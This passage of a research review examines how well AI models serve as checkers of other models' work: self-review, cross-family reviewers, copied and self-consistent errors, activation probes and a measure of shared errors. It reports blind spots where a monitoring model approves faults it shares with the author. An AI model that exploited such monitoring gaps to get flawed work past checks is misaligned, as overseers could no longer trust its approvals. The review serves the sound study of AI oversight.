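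The value of a pass also depends on Luo and colleagues' criteria, which counted confirming that a file existed as a pass even if the agent never looked inside it. However, they counted an error as exposed whenever the output plainly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first failed to notice. The 61.4% is therefore a generous estimate of the share of errors the agents recognised in the first round of checks, though they may have caught more in later rounds. The three language models that labelled the records agreed fully with human labels on only 77 to 87% of a small test set.

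The four strongest agents caught 49 to 58% of their own errors, and the six weaker ones caught 63 to 72%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where stronger models' errors were harder to catch. A strong teacher may therefore be less reliable at catching the kinds of errors it makes itself than its general ability suggests.

Sometimes the task supplies a good check. In one of the 89 tasks, the agent has to complete a Coq proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Coq is a proof checker similar to Lean. GLM-5.2's first proof contained a wrong step, and Coq rejected it and reported the line. The agent then corrected the step and recompiled the proof. The task specified both the statement to prove and the program that checks the proof, so the agent didn't have to invent a test or work out an expected answer.

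The agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they had detected, with rates ranging from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. Their accuracy still rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% at the end.

### A teacher that takes over from the student

Luo and colleagues then used a strong model to teach weaker ones to check solutions. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from complete recordings of the teacher at work, so it sees the teacher check the teacher's own solutions. Those solutions contain different errors from the student's, and probably fewer.

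In the new method, the student works until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over on the same machine with the same history and an added instruction to check the solution, fix any fault and check again. The researchers kept only the recordings whose final solution the official grader accepted. They removed the added instruction and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part, using the student's own part only as context.

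They tested the method on three Qwen3.5 models, with about 7,500 recordings for each, and compared it with ordinary distillation on the same tasks.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The students gained 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points over the untrained models. On a different benchmark of real software problems, ordinary distillation lowered the students' scores by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed them by between −2 and +4. When the researchers varied only who wrote the first solution, the smallest student learned best from its own, reaching 33.3%, compared with 29.2% when the teacher wrote it. Scores varied by a few points between runs, so this difference is less certain than the main result.

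About 7 points of the average gain came from what the students did after their first solution, and the other 5.5 came from better first solutions, which the training never rewarded directly.

The official grader matters to this result because it rejected every recording in which the teacher had overlooked a fault, so the student never learned from those recordings. A teacher that filtered the recordings itself couldn't give this protection. The experiment measured how well the trained students did, not how many of their faults the teacher caught, so it gives little evidence about the teacher as a safeguard. The training may even make a later check by the same teacher less informative, because a student that has learned the teacher's checks will already have applied them to its own work.

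### Judging a program by reading it

A teacher can't always run the student's program, because the program may need data or machines that the teacher lacks. The teacher then has to judge the code by reading it, and loses the advantage of running it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, tested an earlier generation of models on equal numbers of correct programs and "counterfeits", wrong programs that a model is reasonably likely to write and that pass some weak test. Two open models and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of the programs correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and were biased towards accepting programs. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly, without this bias.

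The models also had trouble working out what a counterfeit does. When Gu and colleagues asked them to predict its output on an input where it fails, they often gave the output of a correct program, and seemed to read the counterfeit as if it were correct. In another example, a function had to check whether every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing bracket. The counterfeit only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it would accept a text in which the closing bracket comes first. GPT-3.5 approved it, although it took the order into account when it wrote the function itself, so here the model was better at producing code than at checking it.

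*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports the same reversal more widely. Models from several families were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included programming, multiple-choice questions and multi-step problems. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they overlooked small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions. Explicit criteria made their judgments more accurate.

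These results challenge the assumption that checking is easier than solving, but they don't show that checking is useless, because accuracy at solving and accuracy at checking measure different things. A model that solves 80% of its tasks, accepts 90% of right solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones would judge an equal mix of right and wrong solutions with only 75% accuracy, but 90% of the solutions it accepted from its own work would be right. Models also miss small errors in nearly correct work, which is more worrying for a teacher because a well-trained student will mostly make errors of that kind.

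Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, give an example of a model that knows the relevant fact and still approves the error. They had eleven models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3, two versions of a programming language that treat some operations differently. For example, dividing the whole number 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. On the 20 programs with traps of this kind, 39.7% of the conversions silently changed what the program does. Each model then judged its own conversions in a separate request, without being told who had written them.

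The models approved 83 of their 262 faulty conversions, or 31.7%. One model correctly stated that the division sign works differently in the two versions, but then concluded that the behaviour was the same because the new program used the same sign. Six models approved none of their faulty conversions, while one approved all of them, and three models accounted for 70 of the 83 approvals. The six that approved none may also have objected to many correct conversions.

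Such cases would be easy to check by running the old and new programs on the same inputs, because the old program's behaviour is correct by definition. The teacher would only have to choose the inputs, and dividing 5 by 2 would expose the most common error. Most programming tasks, however, have no older program to compare with.

Errors of interpretation are the hardest to catch by reading. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models each review 2,180 programs. Half were wrong because their author had relied on a false assumption, and each of these was paired with a correct program that the same author had written for the same request. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. For every reviewer, the share of wrong programs rejected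 and the share of correct programs accepted added up to at most 1.15, compared with 1 for blind guessing. A reviewer that accepts 95% of correct programs could therefore catch at most 20% of the wrong ones.

Making a reviewer stricter doesn't help if it can't tell correct code from incorrect code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models frequently judge correct code to have failed its requirements. Explicit criteria help only as far as the model applies them properly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes models that took partial evidence as proof that a criterion was met, and others that added demands the criterion didn't contain. According to *The Verification Horizon*, checking a solution has become harder than producing one for today's coding agents, because any check only approximates what a person wanted. This seems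 right for large, loosely specified tasks, where a program can pass every available test and still not do what was intended. It is less convincing for the Coq proof, where the statement to prove leaves little room for interpretation.

### Reviewers from the author's own family

Gu and colleagues found no sign that models review their own code worse than another model's, as would be expected if shared errors were the main obstacle. A model's plausible but wrong programs confused it about as much as they confused other models, which suggests that some wrong programs look right to every model. Reddy and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models wrote code: at least eight of their eleven models failed on a small core of programs.

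Among newer models, the benefit of a reviewer from a different family depends on which model wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems, without letting either model run the code. GPT-5.5's first drafts solved 71.6% of the problems. This rose to 84.5% after GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts and to 89.7% after Claude reviewed them, so self-review removed a net 45% of the failures and Claude's review 64%. Claude's drafts didn't improve under either reviewer. Some of Claude's advantage as a reviewer may come from greater skill at these problems, which a reviewer from a different family won't always have.

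*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh session. But two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by each model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may again come from the stronger reviewer. Because the errors were planted, they were mostly new, so the study can't show how Claude handles mistakes it is inclined to make.

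OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it on a large scale, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer caught more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and search the whole project than when it saw only the proposed change. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the Codex model. Code authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

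Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known faults with different amounts of reasoning. It found many of them with a small fraction of the compute spent on writing the code. But it always found a larger share in human code than in Codex's, and its results on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The researchers conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened so far. However, the known faults came from an earlier review model's comments that people had confirmed. The test would therefore leave out any fault that both generations of the model overlook, and both are most likely to overlook copied errors.

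OpenAI also made the reviewer deliberately lenient, accepting that it would miss more faults, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The checks that OpenAI uses while training its models aim instead to catch as many mistakes as possible. A teacher that checks a student as a safeguard needs the settings of the training checks, so a company that reuses its review tool for this purpose would have the wrong settings.

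Anthropic reports something similar in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Several Claude agents look for bugs in nearly every change to the company's code, and others try to filter out false alarms. The share of changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures don't show how many faults the agents missed, and in the terminal study the agents' approvals were less trustworthy than their reports of faults. A person still has to approve each change.

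The best figure for faults that passed the checks comes from an Anthropic analysis of past incidents on claude.ai. It found that the company's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These bugs had already passed the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most. Similarly, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5, limited to its five main findings per change, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, but 64.2% of those discovered only after the merge. The same agent did up to 25.5% worse on a company's internal projects than on public ones.

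## Facts and expert judgement

A wrong fact gives a checker much less to examine than a wrong proof or a faulty program. If a student names the wrong author of a novel, its answer contains no steps to test and no code to run. The teacher can only compare the name with what it learned in its own training, and the student may have learned the wrong name from the teacher. One would naturally expect a model that would give the wrong name to accept it too, because recalling a fact and recognising it seem to be the same ability.

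Song and colleagues predicted that having a model judge its own answers to trivia questions would add little, reasoning that those answers depend only on whether the model saw the fact in training. They tested this on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. Four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% (0.5 billion parameters) and 41.5% (72 billion parameters) of them correctly. Keeping only the answers that a model scored highly never raised its accuracy by as much as one point, and sometimes lowered it slightly. The same scoring method had raised these models' accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points on school word problems, so a flaw in the method doesn't explain the trivia result.

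The generation-verification gap doesn't reflect errors that a model repeats in every sample, even if the model would reject them when checking. The Natural Questions result therefore shows that self-checking didn't help these models pick out their right answers, but they may still have been able to reject wrong ones.

### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Some models are better at recognizing right answers than at recalling them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, 1,000 times each. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer wherever a model hadn't produced it, then measured how often different scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Ranking answers by the probability that the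 model would call them true was more accurate than ranking them by the probability that it would write them, for all three models and all four kinds of question.

A better ranking may still not be enough for a safeguard. One of the questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B answers "BMW" with probability 0.76 and "Volvo" with probability 0.01. When it judged the answers, it gave "Volvo" a 0.93 probability of being true, but it gave "BMW" 0.94. If a student had copied "BMW" from this model, the model would approve it.

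The information needed to reject "BMW" was nevertheless in the model. Gekhman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and on the Volvo question it ranked every right answer above every wrong one. On 9% of all the questions, it put the right answer first even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Developers who can read a teacher's activations might therefore get a better check from them than from a judging prompt, but they would have to choose the cut-off carefully. The classifier gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.08 and "BMW" 0.02, so a rule that accepted scores above one half would have rejected both.

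Much larger models also store facts that they can't always recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered without reasoning first. The recall test was strict, because a model had to answer two wordings of the question in each direction. For example, it had to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

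Reversed questions, such as the one about the Boardwalk club, were harder for nearly all the models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed it. In a multiple-choice version, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models, but a multiple-choice question never requires the model to reject every option.

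Calderon and colleagues found that when reasoning models could think before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. A teacher that wrote the student's training answers quickly might therefore catch some of its own factual errors if it reasons at length when checking. This is an inference, because the study measured recall, not whether models can recognize wrong answers.

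### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders can't tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion and similar subjects, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They used one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

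After each pass through the training sentences, none of which were questions, the researchers asked the model to name the cure, to judge the right answer and to judge a wrong one. They asked for each verdict in two ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a tendency to say yes wouldn't help a model. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check that the models hadn't linked the drug with every disease.

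All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, they judged well above chance but could name almost none of the answers. The gap closed later in training, faster in the larger models, although Phi-4 Mini still had some of it at the end. One likely reason for the gap is that producing an unfamiliar name, like writing a long solution, gives the model several chances to go wrong. The training loss, the measure of error that developers usually watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

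The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to name the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. If developers keep training a teacher on new material, it may likewise still recognise facts that it can no longer recall.

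These verdicts were easier than those on copied errors, though, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers and the models were not particularly inclined towards them, unlike Gemma 2 with "BMW".

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The training experiments suggest that a model learns to recognise a fact before it learns to produce it. After very little exposure to the fact it can do neither, after somewhat more it can only recognise it, and after plenty it can do both.

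Davidson and colleagues looked for these stages in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, whose training data they couldn't control. They chose events from 2002 to 2024 that get very different amounts of coverage. The press reports the closing value of the S&P 500 share index everywhere, basketball scores get less coverage, and hardly anyone mentions the winning Mega Millions lottery numbers after the draw. The researchers made false statements by changing the index by up to 2%, the scores by up to ten points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

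The facts passed through the stages in the expected order, and recent events were further along than old ones. Share prices reached the last stage before basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it in any year. Games from around 2013 were in the middle stage for GPT 5.4. It gave the correct score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the invented false ones. Its acceptance therefore raised the odds that a score was right by a factor of about 6.7 (0.80/0.12). If half of a student's scores were right before the check, 87% of those that passed would be right, provided the student's errors were as easy to reject as the invented scores.

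The table gives averages over all three kinds of event. The last column, calculated from the previous two, is the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a statement is true.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 1.5 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 0.7 |
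| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 1.8 |

Davidson and colleagues class the two smaller models in each family as distilled, and report that distillation widens the gap between judging and answering. For GPT 5.4, the gap grows from 28 points in the largest model to 39 in the smallest. This comparison is misleading, because guessing gets half of the verdicts right and almost none of the answers. The smaller models were worse at both tasks, and GPT 5.4 nano's approval of a statement was no evidence that it was true. In the Gemini family, the smaller models lost far more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones.

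The smaller models also rarely gave a right answer that the largest model in the family had missed. If the largest model is a fair stand-in for the teacher, a student can correctly answer few factual questions of this kind that its teacher can't. A teacher that checks by answering the question itself would then reject few right answers because its own answer was wrong.

More reasoning didn't make the models better at these questions. When the researchers raised reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4 mini didn't answer more questions correctly. It accepted 91% of the true statements, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of the false ones, down from 54%, so a teacher that behaved this way would miss more errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains Calderon and colleagues measured, because they compared models that reasoned with models that didn't reason at all.

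A teacher may also judge an answer without knowing anything about the question. Several models declined to name the winning lottery numbers for years they knew little about, but none declined to judge a set of numbers. In one reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers for an August 2002 draw on the grounds that statements in such prompts usually match the record. Asking another company's model as well helps only partly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, 2.3 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

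Davidson and colleagues use the last of the three stages to explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions. If a model has seen a fact often enough to produce it, checking adds nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, since the best Qwen-2 model got 58.5% of the questions wrong. Some of the facts it missed may have been at the first stage, where a model can neither produce nor recognise the answer and the gap is again close to zero.

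The two teams also measured different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer themselves, so a model got credit for recognising a fact it never produced. Song and colleagues filtered only the model's own answers, which rarely include facts that the model recognises but can't produce. Both results can therefore be correct, and they suggest that a teacher may recognise facts it can't recall. This could allow it to reject some of the wrong answers that a student copied from it, but probably unreliably, because models judged their self-consistent errors poorly in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

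### When a fact changes

Davidson and colleagues also tested what happens when the answer to a question changes. They rewrote all the training sentences about an invented fact with a new answer and trained the models on the rewritten sentences alone. The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked for verdicts on the two answers, they accepted both. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer had become false, and the same is true of most real text. A news report about a company's new chief executive rarely points out that older articles are now out of date.

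Davidson and colleagues ran a similar test on the commercial models using weekly music charts, asking whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference faded as the interval grew to five weeks. The models thus found it harder to reject an answer that was true at another time, though this is slightly different from accepting an outdated answer, since each chart remains true of its own week.

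Models can also repeat old facts in what they write. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), Llama and Mistral models received further training on updated facts, then answered 60 questions that asked for a list and so involved those facts only indirectly. Under every training method, their answers reflected the old fact more often than the new one.

This could affect a teacher that its developers update after it has trained a student. The student still gives the old answer, and the updated teacher may approve it. These experiments did not test a teacher with a student, so this is an inference from single models. If it is right, the best way to catch such errors is to compare the student's answer with a fresh answer from the updated teacher, although this check works worst for ordinary copied errors. The updated teacher would no longer give the old answer, so the comparison would expose the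 error, while a judging prompt would probably miss it.

### Clinical judgement and self-consistency

Experts also have to apply concepts to particular cases, as when a doctor decides whether a patient's chest tightness is an emergency. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply a concept the same way when they judge as when they write. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule.

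In each of twelve kinds of test, a model produced something meant to have a given property and then judged whether it did. In one, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the right answer, then answered its own version. In another, it invented an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid. The researchers scored the agreement between the two steps on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like the generator-validator consistency described earlier, this score doesn't depend on whether the model is right.

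To find out whether agreement goes with reliability, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of 215 mistakes that AI models had made in medical conversations and that physicians had confirmed. In one of them, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness. The model put it down mainly to anxiety and mentioned emergency care only in case other symptoms appeared, when it should have given urgent safety instructions. The researchers grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts and measured what share of the mistakes under each concept every model repeated. They then fitted the equation

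log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*C*,

where *A* is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept and *C* is its self-consistency. Including *A* separates the effect of self-consistency from that of medical knowledge as the exam measures it.

The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes (estimated β₂ = 1.116). A one-standard-deviation increase in self-consistency (0.21) multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by *e*^(1.116 × 0.21), or about 1.26. A model that repeated half of the mistakes would then repeat about 56%. The association is significant (*p* = 0.036) after allowing for correlation between results from the same model or the same concept, but the 95% interval for the multiplier is wide, from about 1.02 to 1.57.

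The comparison rests on very few models. Mancoridis and Hitzig mention ten, but they dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the clinical part because its developer had withdrawn access, and their 440 model-concept pairs are consistent with nine. The study is also observational, so other differences between the models could explain the pattern. When the researchers compared concepts within each model, β₂ fell to 0.147 (*p* = 0.66), so they found no significant evidence that a model was more likely to repeat mistakes on the concepts where it agreed with itself most.

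Much of the association also comes from a single test, in which the model gives a right answer with deliberately incomplete reasons and then judges whether the reasons are incomplete. The models judged them incomplete 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1, for example, recognised that it had left out part of the case for admitting a patient to hospital, while GPT-5 judged its incomplete explanation of a girl's knee pain to be complete. Without this test, β₂ falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.24).

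It is odd that this test strengthens the association, because many of the physicians' objections concerned omissions, and a model that notices gaps in its own reasons should repeat fewer of these mistakes. A possible explanation is that the score partly measures a tendency to say yes. In at least half of the twelve tests, "yes" counts as the consistent reply, even when the model is confirming that something is wrong or incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated self-consistency from this tendency.

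Even so, the results give no reason to prefer a teacher whose verdicts agree with its own answers. The score also wouldn't help a hospital decide which topics need a physician's review, because it didn't predict where a given model goes wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig didn't ask the models to judge the clinical mistakes, but Jin and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers about medical images.

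## What happens as checker and author grow alike

Jin and colleagues measured how much more readily a model accepts its own wrong answers than those of other models. By their odds ratios, a model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Distillation makes a student's errors more like its teacher's. How far we can rely on the teacher's approval depends on how much the teacher's catch rate falls as this happens, and on whether the teacher still catches any errors once the two models make the same mistakes.

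### The same model, the same family and other families

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks: satisfiability puzzles, Sudoku, matrix products, school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and exam questions in the sciences and social sciences. The judging prompt told each model that it was a teacher marking a student's answer, though the study wasn't designed around real teachers and students.

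Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers. It was slightly larger when a model checked another from its own family, such as a large Llama model checking a small one, and largest when the two came from different families. More accurate models gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. Compared with weaker models, they also accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

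The differences in gain partly reflect how accurate the authors are. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The gain is 14 points if the author is right half the time, but only 6 if the author is right 85% of the time, because there are fewer errors to remove. A strong model that checks other families will often check weaker authors, which alone makes its gain look better. The false acceptance rate doesn't have this problem, though a strong author's few remaining errors may be harder to catch. The tests by Jin and colleagues are more convincing here because they adjusted for author accuracy.

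Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged how closely two models' lists matched over all the problems. Among 132 pairs of different models, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to the author's. Gains between models from different families fell as similarity rose, while gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. The pattern held for a second measure, the probability the verifier assigns to the author's text. Both measures cover the whole solution, including style and vocabulary, so they can't separate a shared way of writing from a shared mistake.

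The DeepSeek family consists of four models named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The study didn't include DeepSeek-R1, so its results within this family show how students of one teacher check each other. Their gains were small, and the larger students tended to accept more of the others' wrong answers than the smaller ones did. The students may have learned the same errors from their teacher, although their common Qwen ancestry could also explain this. The comparisons across families include these students checking ordinary Qwen models, so they may understate the benefit of an unrelated checker.

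Lu and colleagues found that further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, reduced how much Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models gained from checking their own answers and increased how much they gained from checking those of other model families. Compared with the base models, the trained versions solved more problems and rejected fewer right answers, but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Training a teacher to reason better could therefore make it better at checking other models but worse at checking a student that copies it.

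This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with training compute. But they studied older base models, and the older families in the later study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also gained something from checking themselves. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek students gained almost nothing, probably because they already check themselves as they write. If so, checking still helps these models, but they do it before giving their answer.

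### Tasks with rules and tasks with facts

Of the nine sets of tasks, competition and school mathematics (AIME and GSM8K), satisfiability puzzles and Sudoku were easier to verify than their difficulty would suggest, and they brought larger gains whichever model did the checking. Gains were smaller on common sense, the exam questions, graduate science and matrix products. Lu and colleagues explain that a model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer about chemistry or history as to give one, which fits the evidence on trivia questions.

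Solving a large puzzle can take exponentially long, while checking it is quick. They use this to explain their puzzle results, but their puzzles were small, with only 12 empty cells in each Sudoku and at most eight variables in each satisfiability puzzle. In the sample they print, all six clauses contain the variable *d*, so setting *d* to true solves the puzzle at once. The advantage more likely comes from having the rules in the prompt, since the checker doesn't have to recall them from memory as it would a date.

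Even on these tasks, models gained little from checking themselves. Gains were larger on tasks that models solved more often when the checker and author came from different families, and to a lesser extent when they came from the same family, but there was essentially no such relationship when models checked their own answers. Ease of checking therefore helps a teacher less when it makes the same errors as its student.

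### Errors that a model makes every time

The errors a student copies from its teacher are hardest to catch when the teacher makes them in every sample, because solving the problem again won't expose them. Tan and colleagues studied the closest laboratory equivalent, self-consistent errors.

Self-consistent errors don't go away as models grow. Tan and colleagues counted them in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them were self-consistent. The researchers used a lower temperature than usual, which makes unlikely words rarer and samples somewhat more uniform, so some of these errors would probably vary at the normal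 setting.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in two OpenAI models on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples on 77% of the questions, compared with 62% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate, and 48% of its highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 36% for the smaller model. Part of the consistency came from a preference for options in certain positions, a shortcoming of multiple-choice tests that wouldn't affect a student's free-text answers.

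Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods detect the errors. The score described earlier, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for a method that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones, which can happen when a model repeats its errors more consistently than its correct answers.

A checker's catch rate depends on how many right answers it rejects, so it can't be read from the AUROC alone. The last column of the table converts each AUROC into a catch rate by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the checker rejects 5% of the right answers. The AUROCs are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

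| Method | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the meanings of several fresh answers | 0.88 | 0.46 | 4% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Classifier that reads the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 | 24% |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.92 | 0.83 | 38% |

Comparing fresh answers is the best of the simple methods when errors vary. When the model repeats the same error, this method does worse than chance, and would catch 4% of the wrong answers while rejecting 5% of the right ones. Asking the model whether its answer is true catches about 15% of the wrong answers. The difference between 0.46 and 0.66 measures what remains of the generation-verification gap, since the model can sometimes doubt an answer that it would give every time. The remaining gap is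 small, and acceptance at this level would raise the odds that an answer is right by only about a tenth.

What remained was larger on trivia (average AUROC 0.72) than on science questions (0.61). This is surprising because Song and colleagues found that self-checking helped little on trivia, but they tested whether a model could choose between its own answers to one question, whereas the AUROC compares answers to different questions. A model could score above 0.5 just by being less sure of its answers to obscure questions. That doubt is useful, but the model may not be recognising its mistakes.

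The classifiers in the last two rows, known as probes, did better. Unlike judging prompts, they are small networks that learn from answers already marked right or wrong, so they need a source of truth outside the model. In these rows, each probe learned on one set of questions and was tested on the other.

The second model helped because self-consistent errors were rarely the same in different models. Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B did so on only 9.6% of them. That figure excludes questions on which Llama makes the error only some of the time, so Llama wouldn't necessarily reject the other 90% of Qwen's wrong answers.

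When Tan and colleagues varied the model whose activations they probed, its size mattered more than its family. They collected right and wrong answers to science questions from Qwen2.5-7B and trained probes on five models' activations. The probe on the 7B model's own activations scored 0.825. Probes on two 3B models, one Qwen and one Llama, each scored about 0.813, while those on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.869 and 0.874. A larger model from the author's own family was almost as useful as a larger one from another family. This is encouraging for teachers, which are usually larger than their students and often from the same family. But the 7B model was not the 72B model's student, and a probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use when it gives a verdict.

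### Measuring whether two models err alike

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so simple agreement says little about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure for multiple-choice questions that corrects for this:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has *m* options, then

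*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1).

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers those where both happen to choose the same wrong option. Independent models score 0, and identical models that are sure of their answers score 1.

Two models might each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, and on 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. They agree on 76 questions, so *c*_obs is 0.76. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, so κ is 0.31. An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each model is right or wrong, so it counts all 10 shared failures as agreement and gives 0.38. The distinction matters when a teacher checks by solving the problem again, because it accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same one.

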